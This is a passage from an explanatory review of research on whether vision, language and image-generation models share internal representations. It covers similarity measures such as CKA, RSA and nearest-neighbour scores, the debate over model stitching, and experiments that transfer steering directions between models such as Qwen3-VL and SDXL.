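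On the same six items, CKA is 0.84 and RSA, calculated from distances along the line, is 0.65. CKA is higher because the large gap between animals and vehicles dominates it, while RSA also depends on the order of all the smaller differences.

| Measure | Compares | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | The rank order of all pairwise distances | Any stretching that keeps this order |
| CKA | The overall layout, with most weight on the largest differences | Overall size, and to a large extent small rearrangements |
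| Mutual nearest-neighbour score | Which k items are closest to each item | The order of those k, their distances, and everything further away |

All three measures ignore rotations and reflections, but they can give different results for the same pair of models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that a distortion that keeps the order of all distances leaves every set of neighbours unchanged but can lower CKA, in extreme cases almost to zero.

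A high score on any of these measures does not show what the shared arrangement represents. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents, for example, matched each other closely while using a code that also worked on noise.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even in different media are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. They compare images and sentences to these shadows, and hypothesize that better models recover more of the reality behind them.

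Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from Wikipedia images and their captions. Vision models processed the images, and language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families processed the captions. For each pair of models, the researchers calculated the mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 10 and took the highest value across all combinations of layers. Scores were higher for language models that predicted web text better, and for better vision models. CLIP, which learned from captions, aligned with language models more closely than the other vision models did, but this alignment weakened after CLIP was further trained to sort images into categories.

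Better vision models also arranged images more similarly. Among 78 models, those that did well on more of 19 standard tasks were more alike in which pictures of places they represented as most similar.

The highest score between an image encoder and a language model was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. The test set had 1,024 image-caption pairs, so chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours, a score of about 0.01 (10/1,023). Huh and colleagues leave open whether a score of 0.16 reflects strong alignment plus noise or weak alignment with major differences still to explain.

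The choice of measure also mattered. Their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict, because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not be important.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models may come to represent concepts in similar ways. Fewer representations suit a model that must do many tasks than a model that does only one. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Neural networks also tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for large models to differ.

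They also prove a result for an idealised world made up of separate events. Each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and neither loses any information. A contrastive learner tries to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Under some further conditions, it ends up with embeddings that satisfy

$$\langle f(x_a),f(x_b)\rangle=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

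where c is a constant and P(x_a, x_b) is the probability of the two observations occurring together. For example, if cats and sofas occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 3.9. The probabilities are the same whether the learner sees the events as images or as sentences, so both learners end up with the same similarities.

The assumption that no information is lost does not hold for real captions. Huh and colleagues ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", or how words could convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse. They suggest that two models can align only as far as their inputs carry the same information. In a preliminary test, longer captions increased the alignment between language models and vision models.

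The proof is also about a contrastive learner, which is more like CLIP than like a diffusion model or a captioner that predicts words. It therefore gives only indirect support for expecting a generator and a captioner to converge.

### Alignment and human preferences

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, tested what the alignment between vision and language models depends on. They fitted a linear map from one model's embeddings to the other's, then measured how well it predicted the embeddings of new items. Alignment was low in early layers and highest in the middle and late ones.

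The researchers then edited 1,000 COCO photographs. Turning them grey or rotating them by 15 degrees had little effect on alignment, while removing either the objects or the background lowered it substantially. Scrambling the words of the captions also lowered alignment, but only when the map went from images to text. These results are evidence that the alignment does not come from superficial properties such as colour.

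Another test used the Pick-a-Pic dataset, in which people saw two pictures that image generators had made from the same prompt and chose the one they preferred. The preferred pictures aligned better with the prompts in every pair of vision and language models. From this, He and colleagues conclude that the alignment captures fine distinctions of meaning. But people may prefer one picture because the other lacks something the prompt asked for, such as a cat, and detecting that doesn't require a fine distinction.

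Alignment also rose when He and colleagues averaged the embeddings of several captions of one image, up to about ten, or of several Stable Diffusion images of one caption, up to about seven. It didn't rise when they shuffled the pairs. They describe what remains after averaging as a core of meaning that doesn't depend on the medium. But averaging the embeddings of several pictures of "a dog on a beach" keeps the dog and the beach and blurs the breed, the pose and the weather, so alignment would also rise if the two kinds of model agreed mainly on broad content.

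### Fifteen million neighbours

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that 1,024 items are too few to test for more than broad agreement. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so two models can agree because neither has a closer match to choose. In a larger collection, the models may make different but reasonable choices, with the vision model picking a car in the same pose and the language model picking a caption that names the same model of car.

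A test of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, first a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from LAION.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 means the models' lists of ten neighbours have, on average, about one item in common for every twelve queries. When only the single nearest neighbour was compared, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

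The score would still be far above chance, which is below one in a million for k = 10. Koepke and colleagues reply that chance isn't the relevant comparison, because identical representations would agree on neighbours in a collection of any size. Pairs of models that handle the same medium came much closer to full agreement. Two sizes of OpenLLaMA, or DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 with the larger collections, so the harder test can't be the only reason for the fall.

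The score between vision and language models stayed roughly constant as the collection grew when k was kept at 1% of the collection's size. With a million items, this compares lists of 10,000 neighbours, which can show whether the models group cars with other cars, but not whether they group cars seen from the same angle. In the six-item example, the models likewise agree perfectly on the groups of three but agree little on which member of a group is closest.

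Koepke and colleagues also tested whether alignment with vision models still increases as language models improve. They compared the alignment of 55 language models, including recent ones, with their scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. The trend from Huh and colleagues' older models did not continue in the newer ones. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. The researchers did not improve the vision models at the same time, so the vision models may have caused the levelling off, although it also appeared with the largest DINOv2.

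Koepke and colleagues then used Bahng and colleagues' redrawing data, which contain 11 generated captions for each photograph and 12 generated images for each prompt. Adding captions or images lowered the score, even when they accepted any caption or image from the right source as a match. They regard this as a fault of the measure. If one photograph has 11 captions, a caption's nearest neighbours are likely to be other captions of the same photograph, whereas the photograph's neighbours must be other photographs.

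### Broad categories and fine detail

Models may disagree about neighbours only because captions leave out details of the images. To reduce this problem, Koepke and colleagues had Gemini write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into categories. They compared DINOv2 with 12 language models and used the agreement between vision models as the upper limit for this comparison.

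| Agreement between vision and language models | Share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA, all photographs | 51–58% |
| RSA, within each category | 77–85% |

Longer descriptions helped, but the gains levelled off at 100 to 250 words. Language models agreed closely with one another at every length, with RSA between 0.94 and 0.98 for photographs within a category. The descriptions evidently had enough detail for language models to arrange the photographs consistently, but not in the way that vision models do.

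Koepke and colleagues also reduced each model's embeddings to their main directions of variation. RSA between vision and language was highest, at 0.75, when they kept only three directions, and fell to 0.55 as they restored the others. Agreement between models in the same medium did not fall, so the restored directions weren't just noise. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently. They compare this to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's idea that each species lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*, which only partly overlaps with others.

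Agreement within categories came closer to the ceiling than agreement over all photographs, which fits this conclusion less well. If the models mainly disagreed about which of two dogs looks more like a third, agreement within categories should fall furthest below the ceiling. Part of the disagreement may therefore concern comparisons across categories, such as whether a particular dog and sofa are more alike than a particular truck and boat. RSA gives these comparisons as much weight as any others, although it is hard to say which pair should count as more alike. The evidence that the models share broad categories is stronger than the evidence about exactly where they differ.

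### How much alignment chance produces

Some of the apparent convergence may come from the size of the models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways this can happen.

The first is width, the number of activations in a layer. Even completely unrelated embeddings have a positive CKA if they have many dimensions and there are few items. Shi and colleagues give the expected CKA after random shuffling as

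$$\frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{n-1}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ measure, roughly, how many directions the embeddings of each model vary in. With 1,024 items and 100 directions in each model, chance alone gives 100/1,023, or about 0.10. If a larger language model's embeddings vary in 400 directions, this doubles to 0.20 without any real increase in similarity. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't have this problem, since its chance level depends only on k and n.

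Deeper models get inflated scores on all the measures, because researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. A vision model with 24 layers and a language model with 32 have 768 pairs of layers to compare, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above their average.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the items in one model, so that each photograph gets a random caption, and repeating the whole calculation many times, including the search for the best layers. They then compare the real score s with a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed:

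$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A CKA of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.15/0.75 = 0.20, and anything below 0.25 becomes 0.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 1,024 Wikipedia items. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which items are close to each other but not on the distances between them. The 0.45 correlation is still positive, although they see no systematic rise in the calibrated CKA scores.

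Koepke and colleagues accept the calibration but question whether the agreement that remains after it is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so the models are agreeing on broad categories. The agreement largely disappears when the neighbourhood is proportionally smaller, such as ten items out of a million.

Shi and colleagues object to the calibration. The layer that varies in the most directions has the highest chance level, and it tends to set the threshold even when the best real match is in another layer. As models get larger, the threshold can therefore rise more than the real similarity does. For the first LLaMA models, calibration turned a rising trend in CKA with model size (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85). When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, calibration did not reverse the trend. They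 conclude that convergence of the overall layout is still an open question.

They also agree with Koepke and colleagues that the nearest-neighbour score falls at least partly because ten neighbours cover a smaller region in a larger collection. Two models that match only over large regions still differ over small ones, so this explanation does not remove the disagreement between them.

Comparing models by their minimum spanning trees may add less new information than it seems to. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the smallest total length of links. According to Shi and colleagues, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds that vision and language models also converge in these trees. But the trees always include the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared between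 the vision and language trees. The result therefore mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1.

### Untrained networks can be more alike

Shuffling removes the similarity between two models that comes from the items, so it can't separate learned similarity from similarity that was there before training. Comparing each trained network with an untrained copy makes it possible to tell them apart. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) made this comparison for 14 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, using 800 questions about mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

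| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Training made these models less alike. Usama and Chang suggest that the models had similar representations before training because they are all transformers, a type of network, and so process text in similar ways. The effect of width on CKA is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the nearest-neighbour overlap shows it too.

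The trained models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). The opposite was true for mathematics, possibly because there are fewer ways to do a calculation correctly. If the Platonic hypothesis is right, models that represent reality better should be more alike where they succeed, so the overall result fits it poorly. Usama and Chang still say their findings limit the hypothesis rather than refute it.

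The comparison between trained and untrained models does not transfer directly to vision and language. The language models all received the same questions, and even a random network usually gives similar sentences similar activations. But an image encoder and a language model share no inputs. Before training, nothing connects a photograph of a cat to the word "cat", so untrained pairs of models would probably score close to chance.

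A generator and a captioner that receive the same photographs are more like Usama and Chang's language models. Two untrained networks might both place a photograph of snow near one of a white wall because the pixels are similar. Researchers therefore need to compare the generator and captioner's score with that of untrained networks before they can count a high score as evidence of shared concepts.

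### What image generators' activations show

Almost all of this evidence comes from comparing image encoders with text-only language models, neither of which can generate or describe images. These models are more like the vision encoder and language model that DeepMind connected to build Flamingo, which can caption images, than like a captioner and an image generator.

A few studies measure a generator's own activations. *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024) compared diffusion models' activations with people's choices of the odd one out among three images. The activations matched those choices about as well as the activations of image classifiers trained on much smaller datasets did, and the match got worse as the noise increased.

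The most direct evidence comes from *Gen4U*, in which King, Mahendran and colleagues (2026) gave 1,024 existing videos with added noise to two video generators, Google's Veo 3 and Alibaba's Wan 2.2. The prompt was always generic, such as "A video of a scene", so it couldn't reveal what a video showed. The researchers then calculated the nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) between the generators' activations and those of the language model Gemma 2, which read the videos' captions. They also compared the generators with DINOv2 and with VideoMAEv2, an encoder trained on videos.

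Wan and Veo 3 were both most aligned with the language model and the vision models when the noise level was 60%. Wan's alignment was highest about a quarter of the way through the network, whereas Veo 3's had two peaks. Veo 3 scored higher than Wan, which scored higher than V-WALT, an earlier video generator.

King and colleagues conclude that better generators have richer representations, but three generators are few for such a trend, and they also differ in size and training data. The alignment with language is also not independent of language, because both newer models learned to generate videos from written prompts, which rewarded them for connecting what a scene looks like with how people describe it. King and colleagues point out that nobody trained the generators' internal states to match those of a language model. That is a fair argument against a built-in match, but training on captions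 could still have produced the match indirectly.

With 1,024 videos and k = 10, the measurement has the same limitation as Huh and colleagues'. It can show whether a generator and a language model group the same videos together, such as those of people cooking, but not whether both models place the same two cooking videos closest together.

Developers train some image generators to make their activations resemble those of an existing vision encoder, in addition to predicting noise. *Representation Conditioning for Generation* (2026) reports that among versions of such a generator, those with neighbours more like the encoder's also produced better images. This doesn't show that alignment caused the improvement, because both could increase with further training. If a captioner used the same encoder, it would align with the generator partly because the generator had been trained to resemble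 that encoder.

### What carries over to a captioner and a generator

A good captioner and a good generator probably agree on broad categories. If the captioner represents cats as closer to foxes than to trucks, the generator very probably does too. Image encoders and language models agree in this way even though they share no training, whereas captioners and generators both learn from captioned pictures. King and colleagues' results suggest that generators fit this pattern too.

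The low scores for fine detail are harder to apply. Koepke and colleagues' figure of 0.008 comes from comparing a model that processes pictures with one that processes only text. A captioner and a generator both process pictures, so the scores of 0.35 to 0.62 within one medium may be a better guide. But those scores come from pairs of encoders or pairs of language models. A generator has to keep details that a captioner can discard, such as the exact position of a reflection, and this could make their neighbours less alike.

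Differences in training could also lower some measures more than others. Shi and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which two contrastive models learn the same relations among items but with different losses. With enough data, both models rank all the distances in the same order, so each item has the same neighbours in both, but CKA stays below 1. The losses of a diffusion model and a captioner differ far more than these, so a low CKA between them might only mean that one model stretches the larger distances more than the other does.

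None of these studies compares a generator with a vision-language model that writes descriptions. An experimenter could do so by giving both models the same photographs, as in a matched probing experiment. The collection would have to be large, and the nearest-neighbour score would be calculated for several values of k, from a single neighbour to 1% of the collection. The scores between two generators and between two captioners would serve as ceilings, and the score for untrained copies would serve as the floor. If the single-neighbour score were close to the ceilings and well above the floor, it would be evidence that the models share fine structure, which the existing studies don't provide.

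Even if two models arrange concepts in the same way, they might not use that shared structure. Testing whether they do requires an intervention. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), inserting a word's vector from a text-only language model into a vision-language model, after a fixed rotation, changed which object the second model reported in an image.

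## Whether one model can use another's internal states

In a transfer test, researchers take an internal state from one model, translate it into another model's coordinates, insert it there and check the output. To pass, the inserted state must correctly change what the second model writes or draws, so two models that arrange concepts similarly can still fail. For example, a state that represents an elephant in the first model should make the second describe or draw an elephant.

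Researchers usually restrict the translator to a linear map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, to keep it from doing the recognising itself. Even a linear map is more flexible than one might expect.

### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the basic method, model stitching, in 2015, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recounts. They joined the first part of one image network (the sender) to the last part of another (the receiver) with a small linear layer. For an input $x$ and a join at layer $\ell$, the stitched network computes

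$$B_{>\ell}\big(s(A_{\le\ell}(x))\big)$$

where $A_{\le\ell}$ is the sender up to layer $\ell$, $B_{>\ell}$ is the rest of the receiver, and $s$ is the stitch. Training changes only $s$. If the stitched network is at least as accurate as the receiver was on its own, researchers usually call the two models compatible. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that networks trained on the same task in different ways could be stitched with little loss, and took this as evidence that successful networks learn much the same representations.

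An early result extended the method from images to text. Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, connected frozen image encoders to GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion weights that had learned only from text. A single linear layer turned the encoder's features into vectors that GPT-J received in place of words. The researchers trained this layer on captioned images, then tested it with three encoders that had received different amounts of help from language:

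| Image encoder | Trained on | Caption score (CIDEr on NoCaps) | Captions that name the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 43.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet | Images with category labels | 28.5 | 43% |
| BEIT | Images alone | 18.9 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet, random weights | Nothing | 5.0 | 0.4% |

A comparable system that also adjusted the networks on both sides during training scored 38.7, so the linear map between frozen models did at least as well when it used CLIP.

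Given BEIT's features, GPT-J usually named the wrong animal, but a similar one. The wrong animal and the right one shared 62% of a list of properties, such as having claws or stripes, compared with 68% for NF-ResNet and 59% for CLIP. Merullo and colleagues conclude that language models and vision-only models share mostly coarse concepts based on how things look. Probes showed that BEIT's own features distinguished fine categories less well, so some of the detail was missing before translation. BEIT's features also did not help GPT-J answer questions about images. After four example questions, it answered 31.7% correctly with BEIT's features, 40.3% with CLIP's, and 37.0% with no image.

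### Stitching models that represent different things

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, argue that a successful stitch is weak evidence of what the two models represent. They trained a sender to tell ten plain colours apart and a receiver to recognise grey handwritten digits. Then they trained a stitch to turn red into 0, green into 1, and so on. The stitched network scored 100% on new colour patches at every layer they tried, although the patches contained no digits. This was higher than the receiver's 99.0% on real digits, so the two models were compatible by the usual standard.

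Smith and colleagues found that the sender didn't need to be a network. They made ten random vectors, added noise to produce thousands of variants of each, and stitched these into a digit recogniser, which worked as well as using a network as the sender. Noise also worked in the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet photographs, with a stitched accuracy of 97% to 100%, compared with 76% for the network on its own task. When they joined the front of a photograph recogniser to the end of a birdsong recogniser, just before its last layer, accuracy was 88%, compared with 78% for the birdsong model on birdsong.

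In another experiment, researchers stitched a digit recogniser to itself and trained the stitch to turn every 0 into a 1, every 1 into a 2, and so on. This also worked, especially in later layers. A trained stitch can therefore create a swapped code, such as one in which cats are labelled as dogs, and can remove one just as easily.

Smith and colleagues think stitching worked in these cases because the sender's states formed well-separated clusters. A linear map can send ten vectors to any ten targets, as long as none of the vectors is a weighted sum of the others. Accuracy fell when the researchers added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. Pictures can be misleading in the same way as labels. When the researchers stitched the encoder of a network that reconstructs clothing to the decoder of one that reconstructs digits, photographs of clothes produced recognisable digits.

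Two papers propose changes to the test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that the problem arises because ordinary stitching doesn't account for which differences between inputs each model ignores. It adds a check in the opposite direction, which reduces the failures that Smith and colleagues found. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* recommends fitting the map so that its outputs match the receiver's own states, instead of training it to produce the right final answers.

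Another safeguard is to test the map on concepts that were not used to fit it. A map that pairs ten colours with ten digits at random would not be expected to give a sensible result for an eleventh colour. But if a map fitted without any elephants still correctly converts one model's representation of an elephant into the other's, the two models must relate elephants to everything else in a similar way. Merullo and colleagues' experiment lacks this safeguard, because the captions used to train their linear layer presumably mentioned most of the animals in the test.

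### A direction for every word

Murphy and Brostow used held-out concepts throughout *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026). They started from the Jacobian lens, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2026. For each word, the lens finds the direction inside a model along which a small change most increases the model's tendency to output that word.

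A Jacobian is a table of slopes. Each entry records how much one activation in the last layer changes when one activation in an earlier layer increases slightly. The lens averages these tables over many texts and positions, then combines the average with the word's output weights:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{p'\ge p}\frac{\partial h_{L,p'}}{\partial h_{\ell,p}}\Big],\qquad v_t=J_\ell^\top u_t$$

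Here $h_{\ell,p}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, and $h_{L,p'}$ is the list at the last layer and position $p'$, which is either $p$ or a later position. The model scores word $t$ by multiplying each of the last layer's activations by the matching weight in $u_t$ and adding up the results. The vector $v_t$ is the word's direction at layer $\ell$.

For example, suppose each layer has two activations. Raising the first by 1 raises the last layer's activations by 0.5 and 1, and raising the second by 1 raises them by 0 and 3. If the output weights for "dog" are (2, 1), raising the first activation by 1 raises the score for "dog" by 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 3. The direction for "dog" is then (2, 3), and a small step in that direction raises the score more than a step of the same size in any other direction.

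Different models number and mix their activations differently, so a direction from one means nothing in another without translation. Murphy and Brostow allowed only a rotation, which keeps all lengths and angles the same (reflections also count). After subtracting each model's average direction, they chose the rotation that best matched the two models on a set of fitting words F:

$$R=\arg\max_{Q}\ \sum_{t\in F}\tilde v_t^{B}\cdot Q\,\tilde v_t^{A}$$

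where $\tilde v_t^{A}$ and $\tilde v_t^{B}$ are word $t$'s directions in models A and B, and $Q$ ranges over rotations. If the models have different numbers of activations, the rotation applies to a subspace of matching size.

Suppose model A represents "dog" as (1, 0) and "cat" as (0.8, 0.6), while model B represents them as (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Rotating model A's vectors 90 degrees counterclockwise gives model B's vectors for both words. If model A represents "elephant" as (0.6, −0.8), the same rotation predicts (0.8, 0.6) for model B. Adding this vector to model B's activations should then make it output "elephant", even though the rotation was found using only "dog" and "cat".

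The held-out words matter more here than the restriction to rotations. Ten random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly perpendicular, so a rotation could probably match them to ten arbitrary classes almost as well as Smith and colleagues' stitches did.

Others had already moved steering directions between language models. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports using directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion weights to steer one with 8 billion, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also describes steering large models with directions from small ones. Murphy and Brostow compared 17 language models from five families. For each pair, they fitted a rotation from one model's space to the other's on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others. They also measured the directions' side effects on other words. For example,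 steering towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". The side effects of the rotated directions correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with those of the receiving model's own directions. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, reached 0.78 to 0.85. With a rotation fitted on shuffled words, the correlation was zero or slightly below.

### Changing what Qwen3-VL reports

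To give words a direction inside the vision encoder of Qwen3-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, Murphy and Brostow calculated how a change to its image patches affects the words of its answer. They fitted rotations from four language models on 1,446 words and tested them on 12 kinds of object that were not among those words. Three of the four had learned only from text. To turn a dog into an elephant, they rotated the difference between the language model's directions for "elephant" and "dog" and added it to the patches:

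$$x_p\leftarrow x_p+a\,r\,\frac{\delta}{\lVert\delta\rVert},\qquad \delta=R\,(\tilde v_{\text{elephant}}-\tilde v_{\text{dog}})$$

Here $x_p$ is a patch's activation vector, $r$ is the typical length of such a vector, and $a$ sets the strength. Setting $a = 0.08$, a value chosen using other objects, worked well for rotations.

The clearest test used a picture made of two dog photographs side by side, and the researchers changed only the patches in one half. Qwen3-VL reported the chosen new object, such as an elephant, in that half alone in 92% of tests. The success rate was 100% with Qwen3-VL's own direction and 90% with a real photograph of the new object. Qwen3-VL named the new object in 0.05% of cases when nothing was changed, and a shuffled rotation never worked.

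Steering changed both the object's name and the model's answers to questions about it, such as whether it had legs or wheels. When the old and new objects had different answers, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74% of the time, compared with 6% without steering. Writing the new object's name in the prompt produced that answer only 17% to 21% of the time.

The method can also impose an answer with little help from the picture. On plain grey images, vectors such as elephant minus dog still made the model report the new object 26% of the time. This isn't very surprising, because a word's direction is defined as one that promotes that word in the answer. The elephant direction may not match the state that a photograph of an elephant would normally cause. Using average activations instead lowered success from 80% to 41% with the same 512 fitting words. Cluttered photographs partly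 explain the drop, since the figures were 58% and 47% with clean crops of single objects. Models may be more alike in which changes lead to which words than in the states that pictures produce.

### Changing what Stable Diffusion XL draws

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) encodes prompts with two CLIP text encoders. Murphy and Brostow used 6,980 words to fit rotations from four text-only language models to five parts of these encoders' output. They then gave SDXL prompts such as "a photo of a wardrobe" and added a rotated difference, such as "fish" minus "wardrobe". They used DINOv2 to find which of 40 classes each new image most resembled.

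The table compares these results with those for whole images in Qwen3-VL. GloVe is a set of word vectors computed from how often words occur near each other in text.

| Source of the added direction | Qwen3-VL reports the new object | SDXL draws the new object |
|---|---|---|
| The receiving model itself | 99% | 89% |
| Language models, best linear map | 84% | 66% |
| Language models, rotation | 87% | 55% |
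| GloVe, rotation | 51% | 43% |

In SDXL, controls such as shuffled rotations worked at most 0.2% of the time, so the 55% is not due to chance or damage. The method worked less well on a larger set of 229 further classes, where the rotations produced the new object in 26.3% of images and the best linear map did so in 32.4%.

The GloVe results show how much of this transfer is possible from word statistics alone. GloVe vectors are made without images or a neural language model, but with them SDXL draws the right object in 43% of images. Using language models instead raises this by 12 points. In Qwen3-VL, the gap between language models and GloVe is 36 points, but GloVe vectors have only 300 entries. Limiting the language models' rotation to 300 dimensions lowers their score to 74% and the gap to 23 points.

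### Image classifiers trained without text

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from images paired with text, which could explain why language models' directions work in them. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories without being given any words. They attached the category names afterwards, fitted rotations on a little under 600 of them and tested the rotations on 120 others.

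Transfer was positive both ways for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. Adding a language model's direction for a held-out class to a classifier's patches multiplied the odds of that class relative to other classes by about 20. Adding a classifier's direction for a category to a language model raised the odds of the corresponding word by about the same factor.

These effects are real but partial. On a logarithmic scale, the rotated directions had 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions, and 20% in the opposite direction. About two thirds of the increase in a class's score also went to closely related classes. The intended class rose more than all its close relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. Much of what transfers is evidently a broad category such as "dog", which fits Merullo and colleagues' results with BEIT.

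The classifiers' training also involved some language, because people had chosen the categories and sorted the photographs by name. Encoders trained without such categories did worse. Murphy and Brostow trained simple classifiers on top of DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images alone, and compared the resulting word directions with those of language models. The mutual nearest-neighbour score was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 they got after replacing the encoders' weights with random ones. The image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, a similar model, matched language models mainly because of the text encoders paired with them. All these encoders match language models to some extent in their ordinary activations, so the failure concerns only the directions that affect output.

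This makes the Qwen3-VL result harder to interpret. Its vision encoder has no vocabulary, so the slopes had to be calculated from the image patches through the language model that writes the answers. Before any map was fitted, the ordinary patch activations showed no detectable match with language models, while the word directions calculated through Qwen3-VL's language model did. Part of the agreement may therefore be between Qwen3-VL's language model and the other language model.

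### What has passed between describers and generators

In the SDXL experiment, the language models' directions went into the encoded prompt. The test therefore compares language models with CLIP's text encoders. The network that draws the picture responds to the changed prompt as it would to any other, so the test gives no evidence about how that network represents, for example, which of two objects is nearer.

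No state passed between Qwen3-VL and SDXL either. Directions from language models work in both, but this doesn't imply that a direction from Qwen3-VL would work in SDXL, or the reverse. A language model's direction for "elephant" could contain one part that matches Qwen3-VL and a different part that matches SDXL. Both transfers from the language model would then succeed, but a direct transfer between Qwen3-VL and SDXL could fail.

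Other studies come closer in some respects. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, took the average difference between a language model's states for harmful and harmless versions of the same prompt, and moved it into the text encoders of several image generators. They fitted the maps on harmless text only. One generator was Qwen-Image, whose prompt encoder is a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL. The figures below give the share of images that automatic detectors flagged as unsafe, with Llama 3.1 as the source and a linear map as the translator:

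| Generator | Unchanged | Transferred direction | Its own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flux1-Schnell | 30.7% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 28.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 38.4% | 17.1% | 16.3% | 22.2% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 30.4% | 10.5% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

The transferred directions worked almost as well as the generators' own. The result is most convincing for Flux, where a random direction did very little. In the other two generators, random directions also removed many unsafe images, but probably by damaging the pictures, which matched their prompts noticeably less well. Poppi and colleagues conclude that generative models share representations of safety, but this evidence too concerns how prompts are encoded.

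Researchers have also moved directions between vision-language models. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that emotion directions taken from text in one model selectively steered another after being translated by a map fitted on images. The translated directions had cosine similarities of only 0.18 to 0.29 with the receiving model's own, so a direction can apparently have the intended effect in a model without closely resembling that model's own direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) draws the same distinction for language models, and notes that transfer tests what a direction does in the target model, not whether the two representations are identical.

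In shallow-fusion systems, the image generator receives a vision-language model's internal states. For example, Qwen-Image-Edit edits a picture according to a written instruction, guided by activations from the last layer of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Analysis-by-Proxy* (Baron, Dorfman and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 200 crowded scenes with instructions such as repainting the third scooter from the left. When asked for the target's position, the vision-language model was right in 89.0% of cases, but the complete system changed the right object and nothing else in only 57.5%.

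The two scores measure somewhat different tasks, since an edit can fail by also changing a neighbouring object. But Baron and colleagues also trained a small network to read the target's position from the vision-language model's activations, and it learned faster and was more accurate with middle layers than with the last one. The generator seems to receive its information from a layer where the position is hard to read. Developers trained this generator on these states, so its successes don't show that two independently trained models have compatible representations.

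### An experiment that would close the gap

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that inserts a captioner's internal state into the drawing network of a separately trained generator and tests concepts the translator was not fitted on. Existing methods are sufficient for such an experiment.

The experimenter would choose a captioner and a generator that share no components, and give both the same photographs, prepared as for a matched probing experiment. The experimenter would then fit a linear map, or just a rotation, to predict the generator's activations at each place in the image from the captioner's activations at the same place. The photographs used for fitting would not contain elephants or any of the other test objects.

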